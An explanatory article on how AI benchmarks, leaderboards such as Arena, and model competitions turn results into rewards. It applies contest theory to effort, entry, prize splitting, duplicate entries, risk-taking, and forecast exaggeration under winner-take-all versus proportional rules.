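# Winner-take-all and proportional rewards in AI benchmarks and competitions between models

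## How a contest turns results into rewards

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compare their systems on shared tests, and good results bring them customers, investment, prize money and attention. The developer of the top system may receive the whole reward, several developers may divide it according to how well their systems performed, or each may receive an amount that depends only on its own system's score. Economists have studied the choice between these rules for decades in contests between people and between firms, where it affects who enters and how much effort they put in. In AI, the choice may change what developers and their models optimize.

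### Benchmarks, leaderboards and arenas

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gives the basic recipe: split a dataset into a training part and a test part, let developers use the training part however they like, and rank their models on the test part. MMLU, for years one of the best-known benchmarks for language models, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their results.

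Some leaderboards rank models by people's votes instead of an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, launched by university researchers in 2023 and now called Arena, a visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to hold many different visitors to one grading standard. By November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

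Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

A program then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change any predicted win rate (the share of comparisons in which voters prefer one model's answer to another's). Arena rescales the ratings, and in November 2026 the leader had 1,527 and the runner-up 1,520. If 400 points stand for odds of ten to one, as in chess, a seven-point lead means a win rate of about 51%. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model in first place won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in twentieth.

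Arena gives every model its own rank, without ties, even when the votes can't clearly separate the models. A separate column, the "rank spread", shows the best and worst rank that the margins of error allow. In one snapshot of the Arena text leaderboard, the rank spread was first to third for the leader and first to eighth for the model in third place.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the formula also assumes, among other things, that the votes come from an unbiased sample of match-ups. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) checked the predicted odds against 1.8 million Arena votes and found them about 9% too close to even for closely related models, such as two versions from the same laboratory. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard's order. The French government's arena uses the same formula, and *compar:IA* (2026) advises readers to treat the arena's rankings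 as indicative.

### Five ways to pay for a result

A winner-take-all contest pays the whole prize to the best performer. A top-k rule splits the prize among the k best performers, for instance equally. A lottery contest also has a single prize, but it picks the winner at random, and each entrant's probability of winning equals its share of total performance. A proportional-prize contest divides the prize money according to those same shares. Absolute scoring pays each entrant for its own score, regardless of how its rivals perform. Proper scoring rules, which reward honest probability forecasts, are an example of absolute scoring.

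Suppose three models score 72, 70 and 58 on a benchmark, a total of 200 points, and a sponsor offers a prize of 100. Under absolute scoring, the sponsor pays 0.50 per point.

| Rule | Model A (72) | Model B (70) | Model C (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2, equal parts | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Lottery contest | 36% chance of 100 | 35% chance of 100 | 29% chance of 100 |
| Proportional prize | 36 | 35 | 29 |
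| Absolute scoring | 36 | 35 | 29 |

Incentives depend on how much the payment changes when a score changes. If B gains three points, it overtakes A and receives the entire 100 under winner-take-all, while its proportional prize rises by about 1. If C gains three points, it stays in last place and still receives nothing under winner-take-all or top-2, but its proportional prize also rises by about 1.

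The last two rows of the table match only because of the rate per point. If C improves from 58 to 88, A's payment under the proportional prize falls from 36 to about 31, although A is as good as before. Under absolute scoring, A still receives 36, but the sponsor's bill rises from 100 to 115. Absolute scoring therefore removes the rivalry, but the sponsor can't fix the budget in advance.

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, fit most of these rules into one formula. They write it for two contestants, and it extends directly to more. An entrant with performance y receives

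y^r / (sum of all entrants' y^r),

where the exponent r sets how sharply the reward responds to differences in performance. With r = 1 the result is a proportional prize if one reads the number as a share, and a lottery contest if one reads it as a chance. As r grows the leader's part grows, and with r at infinity the leader takes everything. For the three models above, r = 3 gives payments of about 41, 38 and 21; r = 10 gives about 53, 40 and 6; and r = 100 gives 94, 6 and practically nothing. Winner-take-all and proportional prizes are two points on a scale of steepness, and a real reward can lie anywhere between them.

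### Why proportional shares depend on the unit

Proportional shares require a score with a meaningful zero, and they also depend on whether the score measures correct answers or errors. Two models with accuracies of 98% and 96% would divide a prize of 100 into 50.5 and 49.5. Their error rates are 2% and 4%, so a sponsor who paid in inverse proportion to errors would give them 67 and 33. Both measures are correct, and which one is more useful depends on whether users care about the answers they can use or the mistakes they have to catch.

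Changing the unit of the score can have the same effect as changing the exponent. For example, squaring every score before dividing the prize is equivalent to doubling r. Calling a reward steep or flat therefore means little without naming the score it is based on. Winner-take-all and top-k rules do not have this problem because they use only the order of the entrants, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the payments unchanged.

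Arena ratings are an awkward basis for proportional prizes because their zero point is a convention. Two models rated 1,527 and 1,520 would split a prize almost evenly. Subtracting 1,500 from both ratings doesn't change the win probabilities the Bradley-Terry formula gives, but it changes the split to 57 to 43. The example that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source rating code, has a leader at 1,124, and the gap between that rating and 1,527 shouldn't be read as a measure of progress. Win rates would be a better basis for proportional prizes on an arena.

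How a contest defines its score can matter more than how it splits the reward. Until September 30, 2026, Arena's "steerability" measure for AI agents counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) acknowledges that models that made more mistakes had more chances to score, while a model that was right from the start got no credit. Every payment rule in the table would have carried that flaw into the rewards.

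### Who responds to the reward

"The contestant" can mean three different parties in AI, and each meets the reward in its own way.

The developer is a company or research group that spends money to build a model and hopes to earn it back. Test results have long affected funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech benchmark, on which AI did no better than simple statistical methods, helped cause a long shortage of research funding. Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that chief executives now quote their MMLU scores to shareholders. Rankings reach an even wider audience; for example, MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), a note from a bank, reprinted Arena's top 40 as a numbered list for business readers.

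A developer may be competing for more than overall first place. Hays and colleagues point to OpenAI, which entered open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in the arena although they were clearly weaker than its flagship. In their mathematical model, a developer therefore gets a reward for first place on any of several boards, such as the best open model or the best model below a certain cost. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also allows developers to prepare their entries by testing several unreleased variants privately.

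For a model in training, a reward is a score that the training program gives its outputs. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer decides whether the score compares an output with a rival's or grades it on its own. A public leaderboard affects training only through what the developer chooses to train on, which may include the conversations that Arena shares with the developer after testing an unreleased model.

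Finally, someone can give a finished model the rules of the contest it is competing in, for example by writing in its instructions that only the best of five answers will win. The model's weights stay fixed, so any change is in how it behaves during that session.

Evidence about one of these parties may not apply to the others. A developer bears the cost of its own effort, much like the contestants in economic theory, but a model in training does not. A model that reads about a cash prize also has no obvious use for the cash.

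### How steeply the market pays

Leaderboards rank models, but customers and investors decide what first place earns compared with second or tenth. "Winner-take-all" is therefore an assumption about the AI market that needs testing.

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major AI company. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales there from February 2024 to October 2026. The paper models a version's market share with the same kind of formula as a contest prize, using price-adjusted capability in place of performance. It estimates an exponent of about 3 on one capability index. If the benchmark used the same units as that index, scores of 72, 70 and 58 would earn the payments of 41, 38 and 21 given above, which is far from winner-take-all.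 The same demand looks much steeper when capability is measured in standard deviations, since one extra standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about fifteen.

Revenue on OpenRouter is concentrated, with the ten largest model versions taking 88% of it in the median week. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone held more than 80% in early 2025, which is close to winner-take-all. Then Anthropic released a successor, and a month later the older version had only about a quarter of that share left. A lead brings in a lot of revenue, but usually not for long. Zhang and colleagues find that the typical version near the frontier loses half its revenue share in twelve weeks.

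Other data show room for more than one winner. Among the open-weight models in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), the most popular accounts for 32% of the displayed requests and the next for about 25%. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) finds that applications commonly use several models at once, and that some new releases mainly attract new users while others mainly take them from rivals. *State of AI* (2026) reports heavy use of both expensive closed models and cheap open ones, apparently for different kinds of work. Even Arena's text page now highlights, alongside the overall leader, a "daily driver" at a tenth of the leader's price and an "efficient" model at a hundredth.

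Revenue seems to rise steeply with capability within each market segment, and there are several segments. This pattern may not hold outside OpenRouter, where buyers can change models by editing one line of code. The marketplace's data also exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the model developers' own consumer apps. Zhang and colleagues relate revenue to measured capability, which leaves open whether ranking first earns a premium beyond the one for quality. The data don't cover investment and publicity, where the premium for being first could be larger.

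### What an equilibrium is

To predict how contestants will respond to a reward rule, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no participant gains by changing only their own choice. For example, two developers might have models that both score 70. Each can spend 30 to raise its model's score to 72, and a tie splits the prize of 100 evenly.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each can spend 30 to raise its model's score from 70 to 72. In a winner-take-all contest where ties split the prize, each receives 50 if neither spends. But either one could then spend 30, win the whole prize and keep 70, so this is not an equilibrium. If both spend, they tie again and keep only 20 each. A developer that stopped alone would get nothing, so both spending is the equilibrium, even though both would be better off if neither spent. In a proportional-prize contest,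 spending alone raises a developer's share only from 50 to 50.7, which is not worth 30, so the equilibrium is that neither spends.

Cason and colleagues derive their equilibrium prediction for players who are self-interested and risk-neutral. Risk-neutral players value a 36% chance of 100 as much as a certain 36, so it makes no difference to them whether the formula gives them a share of the prize or a chance of winning it. For these players, the lottery contest and the proportional-prize contest therefore have the same equilibrium.

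## What contest theory predicts about effort and entry

Contest theory usually treats effort as money that a contestant spends and can't get back, whether or not it wins. Economists work out who enters, how much each contestant spends in equilibrium, and how much of the prize remains as profit.

### Effort in lottery and proportional-prize contests

Take n identical, risk-neutral contestants competing for a prize V in a lottery contest. One of them spends x and the others together spend Y. Its expected profit is

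V · x / (x + Y) − x.

The first part is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning, and the second is the cost. Spending a little more pays as long as the first part rises faster than the second. The first part rises at the rate V · Y / (x + Y)², which falls as x grows, so the contestant stops where

V · Y / (x + Y)² = 1.

In equilibrium identical contestants all spend the same amount. Then Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx, which turns the condition into V(n − 1) / (n²x) = 1, or

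x = (n − 1)V / n².

With V = 100 and n = 4, each contestant spends 18.75 and the four together spend 75. Each has an expected prize of 25 and an expected profit of 6.25. If one contestant raised its spending to 25 while the others still spent 18.75, its chance of winning would rise to about 31%, but its expected profit would fall to 5.8. Cutting its spending to 10 would lower its expected profit to 5.1.

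The same derivation applies to the proportional-prize contest, where x / (x + Y) is a contestant's share of the prize instead of the chance of winning it. The two contests differ only in the spread of outcomes. The lottery leaves one contestant with a profit of 81.25 and the other three with a loss of 18.75, while the proportional prize gives all four a certain profit of 6.25. People in laboratory experiments respond to this difference.

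The expected profit, V/n², also determines how many contestants enter. If entry costs 5, not counting effort, a fourth contestant still expects a small profit. A fifth stays out because its entry would reduce everyone's expected profit to 4, less than the entry cost.

Economists chose the formula partly for convenience, but also because only this type of formula meets three conditions, according to classic proofs cited in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024). More effort must raise a contestant's own chance of winning and lower everyone else's, the odds between two contestants must not depend on a third, and multiplying everyone's effort by the same number must leave their chances unchanged. The name "Tullock contest" covers the whole family, including versions with an exponent r other than 1.

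Below a cutoff, each contestant's effort rises in proportion to the exponent r. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a profit formula for n identical contestants, which implies that each spends r(n − 1)V / n² competing for a prize worth V when r is below n/(n − 1). At or above that cutoff, competition uses up the entire prize and expected profit is zero. The cutoff is 2 for two contestants and 1.33 for four.

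Zhang and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 3 for sales on OpenRouter. That is above all of these cutoffs, but it isn't directly comparable with them because it applies to capability rather than spending. If doubling a model's capability took sixteen times the spending, an exponent of 3 on capability would be only 0.75 on spending, and four equal developers would together spend about 56% of the amount at stake. A market can therefore reward capability steeply and still leave developers a profit, if capability is expensive enough to raise.

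### Why an all-pay auction uses up the prize

In an all-pay auction, the contestant that spends the most wins for certain. No fixed amount of spending can be an equilibrium. If the prize is 100 and everyone spends 40, any contestant can win by spending 41. Rivals keep raising their spending until it approaches 100, when a contestant does better by spending nothing. But once its rivals have dropped out, a contestant can win again with a small amount. Contestants therefore have to choose their spending at random.

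When two equal contestants compete for a prize worth 100, each spends a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A contestant who spends 30 wins 30% of the time, so the expected prize is 30 and the expected profit is zero. The same is true of every other amount in that range, so neither contestant can do better than choosing at random. On average, each spends 50, for a total of 100.

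The argument extends to more contestants. At the bottom of its range, a contestant spends almost nothing and almost certainly loses, so its expected profit is zero. It randomizes only among equally profitable amounts, so its expected profit is zero throughout the range. Since this is true of every contestant, their total expected spending equals the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, proved that this holds in every equilibrium between equally strong contestants, including those in which only two compete and the rest spend nothing.

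The table compares the rules for a prize of 100. The last column assumes that all contestants randomize in the same way.

| Contestants | Lottery or proportional: each spends | Lottery or proportional: total | All-pay auction: expected total | All-pay auction: expected highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 67 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 100 | 57 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 100 | 53 |

### Noise in the measured result

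Benchmarks measure ability with some error, so the better model can lose. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, built the standard model of such contests to explain pay inside firms. Two workers each choose how much to invest in skill, and each worker's output is their skill plus luck. The worker with the higher output receives the larger of two fixed payments, regardless of the margin.

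In equilibrium, each worker invests until

(winner's prize − loser's prize) × g(0) = cost of one more unit of skill.

Here g(0) measures how likely a near tie is. This matters because a small improvement changes the result only when the two outputs are close. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, g(0) is about 0.28/σ.

Suppose two equally good models compete on a benchmark, and first place pays 100 more than second. If luck gives each score a standard deviation of one point, improving a model raises its expected prize at a rate of 28 per point. If the standard deviation is two points, the rate falls to 14, and the sponsor has to double the gap between the prizes to restore the incentive. The gap determines effort, and the overall level of the prizes determines whether anyone wants to enter. When there is very little luck, there is no equilibrium in which each competitor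 invests a fixed amount, just as in the all-pay auction.

Lazear and Rosen also considered a piece rate, a form of absolute scoring that pays workers a fixed amount per unit of output. If workers are risk-neutral, a tournament with the right gap between prizes produces the same investment as the best piece rate, so the choice between them depends on whether ranks or amounts are easier to observe. Chatbot Arena relies on comparisons for a similar reason. If workers dislike risk, the two schemes lead to different results.

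Noise weakens winner-take-all incentives more than proportional ones. Cason and colleagues calculated equilibrium efforts for two contestants, a prize of 100, and a cost equal to effort squared, divided by 100. In their model, a random factor multiplies effort. It ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 with less noise and from 0 to 2 with more. The extra noise lowers winner-take-all effort from 70.7 to 50, or 29%. In the lottery and proportional-prize contests, effort falls from 34.6 to 31.1, or 10%. Even with the extra noise, winner-take-all still produces the most effort.

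### One prize or several

In 1902, the statistician Francis Galton proposed that a contest organizer with £100 in prize money divide it three to one between first and second place. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) notes that Galton never said what the organizer wanted to achieve. The paper assumes that the organizer wants to maximize total effort and that contestants know their own abilities but not their rivals'.

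Moving money from the first prize to a second prize makes the ablest contestants try less hard, because finishing second is less of a loss. Contestants of middling or low ability try harder because they now have a realistic chance of winning something. Moldovanu and Sela showed that the drop in effort outweighs the increase if each extra unit of effort is as hard as the last (linear costs) or easier (concave costs). A single prize then produces the most total effort, whatever the mix of abilities. If each extra unit is harder than the last (convex costs), several prizes can be better.

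The result depends on contestants not knowing exactly how able their rivals are. When contestants are equally able, know it, and have linear effort costs, an organizer can divide the money in any way among all places except the last without changing total effort. Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, found that with even slight uncertainty about abilities, a single prize produces the most total effort, as long as effort costs are linear or concave and all contestants' abilities come from the same distribution.

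Convex costs seem more realistic for benchmarks, where the last few points often take the most work. *Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) proved that when identical contestants have such costs, making prizes more unequal always reduces effort, and so does adding contestants. The best scheme pays everyone the same except the contestant in last place, who gets nothing.

For example, four identical contestants compete for 100 in prize money and are ranked only by effort, which again costs effort squared divided by 100. Under winner-take-all, each spends 25 on average, but the amounts range from 0 to 100, and average effort is 40. If the first three places pay 33.3 each, average spending is still 25, but nobody spends more than 33.3, and average effort rises to about 49. Because an effort of 100 costs four times as much as an effort of 50, the same average spending produces more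 effort when spending varies less.

Aversion to losses is another reason to share prizes. In *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* by Ryvkin and Wu (2026), a contestant compares the prize it gets with the one it could have gotten. A chance P of winning a prize d, with nothing otherwise, is worth

[P − θ · P(1 − P)] · d,

where θ is the strength of loss aversion. If θ = 2, a 25% chance of winning 100 is worth −12.5, so the contestant would stay out even if competing were free. A 75% chance of winning 33.3 is worth +12.5.

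Ryvkin and Wu look for the scheme that guarantees the most effort when the organizer knows only that costs are convex and not too high overall. They again find that everyone but the last should get an equal prize. If θ is above 1, last place should also get a smaller prize. Some contestants still stay out under this scheme, and more do so as loss aversion grows, so low participation isn't proof of badly designed prizes. Sharing prizes can also insure contestants who simply dislike risk.

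In other models with convex costs, a single prize works best. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) conclude in *Choosing Your Own Luck* that winner-take-all maximizes expected effort for any cost curve if contestants can also choose how risky their performance is. *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests* also recommends giving the whole pool to the winner, if there is an equilibrium where all contestants choose the same fixed level of effort. The best prize structure therefore depends on how much luck affects the ranking and who controls that luck, as well as on the shape of the cost curve.

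### When only the best entry counts

Most of these results concern total or average effort. But a company that needs one model for one task, and can run as many copies as it likes, gets little from the second-best entry. It cares more about the highest effort, which Yoon (2014) treats as a separate goal in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*.

For such a buyer, the example with convex costs gives the opposite answer. Under winner-take-all, the highest of the four efforts averages about 73. When three places share the prize, no contestant's effort ever exceeds 58. Sharing raises average effort by about a fifth but lowers the best effort by at least as much. Moldovanu and Sela's analysis supports the same conclusion, because a second prize reduces effort among the most able contestants, who are the most likely to produce the best entry.

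In the all-pay auction with four contestants and linear costs, an average of 43 out of every 100 units of effort go into losing entries, and the contestants bear that loss. Adding equally able contestants doesn't help the buyer either, because the expected best effort falls from 67 with two contestants to 53 with ten. A larger field is more useful when abilities differ and the buyer doesn't know who is best.

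### Unequal entrants

The discouragement effect is the idea that a weak contestant gives up against a strong one, who can then relax. Suppose a prize is worth 100, and developer B pays twice as much as developer A for each unit of effort. Baye and colleagues show that one can treat this as a contest with equal costs in which the prize is worth 100 to A and 50 to B.

In an all-pay auction, B never puts in more than 50 units of effort, because the prize isn't worth more effort than that to B. A therefore has no reason to go beyond 50 either. In equilibrium, A picks an effort between 0 and 50 at random, for an average of 25. B makes no effort half the time and averages 12.5. Together they average 37.5, whereas two developers as weak as B would average 50. Replacing one of those two with the stronger A thus lowers average total effort by a quarter. A third developer weaker than B wouldn't compete.

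Lottery and proportional-prize contests keep more of the weaker entrants than the all-pay auction does. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) uses a rule under which a contestant who values the prize at v receives a share of 1 − X/v, where X is everyone's total effort, and drops out if v is below X. If two contestants value the prize at 100 and 50, their total effort is 33.3 and they receive two thirds and one third of the prize. A third contestant with a value of 40 would make no effort in the all-pay auction, but under this rule it enters and gets about 9%. The paper studies the rule for blockchain services, which need several independent suppliers and would be vulnerable if the cheapest one took all the work.

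Economists disagree about whether inequality between contestants lowers total effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the answer often depends on the comparison. Two contestants who value the prize at 100 and 50 exert a total effort of 33.3 in a lottery contest. Two equal contestants with values of 75, the same average, would exert 37.5, so inequality seems to reduce effort. But two with values of 60 would exert 30, so compared with them, inequality seems to increase it. They also construct a tournament in which total effort rises as the contestants become more unequal. However, Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, identifies a broad family of noisy contests in which inequality reliably discourages effort. For the all-pay auction, *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard,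 2010) shows that the fall in total spending depends on contestants knowing each other's strength.

The claim that weaker contestants reduce their effort is better supported than the claim that stronger ones do. In several of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples, the stronger contestant works harder as the gap between contestants grows. In a laboratory study, *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm (2016) found that participants reduced their effort against stronger opponents but did not change it against weaker ones.

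Contestants can also become discouraged in contests with several rounds, because those who fall behind may see little point in continuing. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected total effort in such contests is always below the value of the prize. The upper limit on expected effort approaches the full value of the prize as the minimum number of rounds increases.

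### Splitting one entrant into several

In a lottery or proportional-prize contest where effort is money, a contestant can't gain by entering under several names. Garimidi and colleagues give a short proof that a contestant's entries together receive a share based on their combined spending, so one entry with the same total does equally well. For example, someone who spends 18.75 against three rivals who each spend the same amount gets 25% of the prize, whether they submit one entry or three entries of 6.25.

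This depends on the exponent being exactly 1. With r = 0.5, dividing the same spending among four entries doubles their combined weight and raises the share from 25% to 40%. With r = 2, the same split lowers the share from 25% to about 8%.

It also depends on developers having to pay for the score that each entry earns. A copy of an AI model costs almost nothing and earns the same score as the original. In the earlier example, three models score 72, 70 and 58 and receive 36, 35 and 29 from a prize of 100. If the developer of the weakest model enters it twice, the two entries together receive 45, and the best model's payment falls to 28. With ten entries, that developer collects 80% of the prize. Absolute scoring has a similar weakness if the sponsor pays for every entry, but the extra money comes from the sponsor instead of the rivals.

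Under winner-take-all, a developer gains nothing by copying a losing model, but under top-k rules the developer of the leading model can enter a copy and take second prize as well. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) analyzes this problem in open challenges that pay for improvements on a record and let anyone register any number of identities. One rule it examines divides a prize equally among all identities whose improvements reach a threshold. If three others qualify, an honest participant with one identity gets 25 out of 100. A participant whose improvement is large enough to meet the threshold three times can split it among three identities and get 50.

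Participants can also split an improvement into steps. Suppose a sponsor pays 1 per point gained plus a bonus of 5 for each new record. A ten-point improvement earns participants 15 if they submit it all at once, but 60 if they submit it one point at a time. Without the bonus, it would earn 10 either way.

Organizers can remove the incentive to create extra identities by shrinking the pool as the number of entries grows. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives a formula for identical participants in which a sponsor with budget R divides nR / 2^(n−1) equally among n entries. For a budget of 100, two entries receive 50 each. If one participant adds a second identity, the pool shrinks to 75 and each entry receives 25, so that participant still gets 50. But honest participants shrink the pool just as much, and ten of them would share about 2 of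 the original 100.

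## Why rewarding only first place encourages gambling

Contestants can often choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. Suppose a developer knows that a rival's model will score 75 on a benchmark. The developer's own model will score 70 if it is trained with a familiar method. An untested method is equally likely to produce a score of 80 or 40, which averages 60.

| Reward rule | Safe method | Gamble |
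|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, prize of 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Proportional prize of 100 | 48 | 43 |
| Absolute scoring, 0.50 per point | 35 | 30 |

Under winner-take-all, the safe method always loses, while the gamble wins half the time, and losing by 35 points is no worse than losing by 5. In a proportional-prize contest, the safe method earns 70/145 of the prize, or about 48%. The gamble earns about 52% if it succeeds and 35% if it fails, for an average of 43%.

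A proportional prize discourages even gambles that leave the average score unchanged. A method that is equally likely to score 90 or 50 has the same average as one that always scores 70, but it earns less, only 47 on average, because each extra point adds less to the developer's share than the one before. Absolute scoring favors neither method.

Rewards between proportional and winner-take-all can strongly favor higher scores without making the original gamble the better choice. If the exponent r in the general prize formula is 3, the safe method earns 45 and the gamble earns 34. The gamble earns more only once r rises slightly above 10.

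The gamble can help customers who need only the best model. If the developer plays safe, the best model scores 75. If it gambles, the best model scores 80 half the time and 75 otherwise. But this helps only if the 80 reflects real ability, because a customer gains nothing from points won by luck on the test and may pick the worse model.

### Who gambles and who plays safe

If the rival's model scored 65, the safe method would be certain to win, while the gamble would win only half the time. Winner-take-all therefore gives contestants a reason to take risks when they are behind and to avoid them when they are ahead.

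Having many rivals also encourages gambling. Suppose ten developers can each choose between these two methods, and ties split the prize. If all ten play safe, each receives 10. A developer that switches to the gamble wins the whole prize half the time, so it expects 50. If all ten gamble, each expects 10, but a developer that went back to the safe method would win only if all nine rivals failed, which has a 1 in 512 chance. Everyone gambling is therefore an equilibrium, although it lowers the average score from 70 to 60. With only two developers, switching to the gamble wouldn't raise the expected prize.

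Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, added a choice of risk to Lazear and Rosen's tournament model. In the only equilibrium, contestants take excessive risks and put in little effort. As in the original model, effort does less to improve a contestant's chance of winning when luck matters more. Hvide proposes giving the highest prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output, which can support an equilibrium with low risk and high effort. This rule would suit a benchmark poorly because the sponsor wants exceptional results.

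In *Gambling in Contests*, Seel and Strack (2012) studied a contest where contestants choose only how much risk to take. It resembles a casino tournament in which each contestant starts with, say, 100 chips, bets in private and can stop at any time, but has to stop when the chips run out. Whoever ends with the most chips wins the prize, and the chips are worth nothing.

If the bets are fair, two contestants in equilibrium each finish with between 0 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. A contestant who finishes with 120 chips beats such a rival 60% of the time. Another fair bet of 20 chips would either raise that to 70% or lower it to 50%, which still averages 60%, so neither contestant can gain by betting more or less.

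With n contestants, the probability of finishing with x chips or fewer is

(x / 100n)^(1/(n − 1)),

for x up to 100n. The median contestant finishes with 100 chips when there are two contestants, 50 when there are four and only 2 when there are ten. In a field of ten, most contestants lose nearly everything in pursuit of a total that could reach 1,000.

Sharing the prize reduces this risk-taking. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) extends the model to a prize for every rank and shows that the whole prize schedule determines how much risk contestants take. With four contestants and equal prizes for the first three, its method gives an equilibrium where nobody finishes with more than 133 chips and the median is 117. Under winner-take-all, the same contestants could finish with up to 400 chips.

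Contestants may accept bets that lose chips on average. If everyone else stops at 100, a contestant can win by getting slightly ahead, which is very likely even with slightly unfavorable bets. Seel and Strack found that total losses are largest when the bets are only a little unfavorable, because contestants then bet for longer. In one case with two contestants, their formula gives an average loss of 8.6 chips each when bets lose an average of 0.01 chips per unit of time. When bets lose ten times as much per unit of time, the average loss is only 1.5 chips each. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) later tested these predictions on people.

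A contestant that starts behind takes more risk. If it has 50 chips, its rival has 100, and all bets are fair, it bets until it has either 100 chips or none. It reaches 100 half the time and then plays as its rival does, so it wins half of those contests, or a quarter overall.

The leader in this model bets too, because the contestants can't see each other's chips. If it always stopped at 100, the rival could reach 101 and win almost half the time. Betting makes the leader's total unpredictable, and it wins three quarters of the contests. In a model by Anderson and Cabral (2007), which Seel and Strack summarize, contestants can watch each other. There, both take risks until one has a large enough lead, and then the leader switches to the safe option. AI developers fall between these two cases, since they can see the scores of released models but not of models their rivals are still training.

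### Why the quadratic score rewards honesty

Some forecasting competitions now include AI systems. Forecasters give probabilities for events such as elections or basketball games, and the organizer scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Forecasters can take risks just by changing the probabilities they report.

The most common formula is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. If a forecaster reports probability r, the loss is

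(r − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Some organizers subtract the loss from 1 so that higher scores are better.

Suppose the forecaster believes that the true probability is p. The expected loss is then

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first part of the result doesn't depend on r, and the second is smallest when r equals p. An honest forecast therefore has the lowest expected loss, which makes the quadratic score a proper scoring rule. For an event with a 60% chance, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.24, while a forecast of 100% has an expected loss of 0.40.

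Some reasonable-looking scoring formulas reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. If the loss were the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), a forecaster who believed an event was 60% likely would have an expected loss of 0.48 for reporting 60%, but only 0.40 for reporting 100%. Benchmarks that don't penalize wrong answers have a similar flaw, because guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

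Delayed rewards can undermine even a proper scoring rule. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied forecasts of when an event, such as the start of a war, will happen. Organizers score these forecasts after the event, so forecasters who prefer earlier rewards have a reason to overstate the chance that it will happen soon. They found strong evidence of this distortion in data from a forecasting tournament.

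### How a single prize distorts forecasts

The quadratic score rewards honesty if the organizer pays each forecaster according to that score. Most competitions instead give a prize to the forecaster with the best total.

Suppose eleven forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance. If they all report 60%, they tie, and each has about a 9% chance of winning a random draw. If one reports 100% instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Exaggerating raises the forecaster's expected loss from 0.24 to 0.40, but a forecaster who cares only about winning still benefits.

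If the other ten forecasters report 60%, reporting 61% wins as often as reporting 100%. But a rival could then beat 61% by reporting 62%, and so on up to 100%. Once enough forecasters report 100%, it becomes better to report 0% and hope that the event doesn't happen. In equilibrium, seven of the eleven report 100% and four report 0%, even though they all believe the probability is 60%.

*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves a general version of this result. With enough forecasters, in every equilibrium where none of them randomizes, all forecasts are 0% or 100%, and every possible combination of outcomes has at least one forecaster who predicts it exactly. The winner's forecasts therefore give little information about the underlying probabilities.

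*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models people who value both their own score and doing better than another forecaster. In the model, these forecasters typically have an incentive to exaggerate their probabilities toward 0% or 100%. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this can make forecasters with sound judgment look overconfident, although someone who understands the forecasters' incentives can partly correct for the exaggeration.

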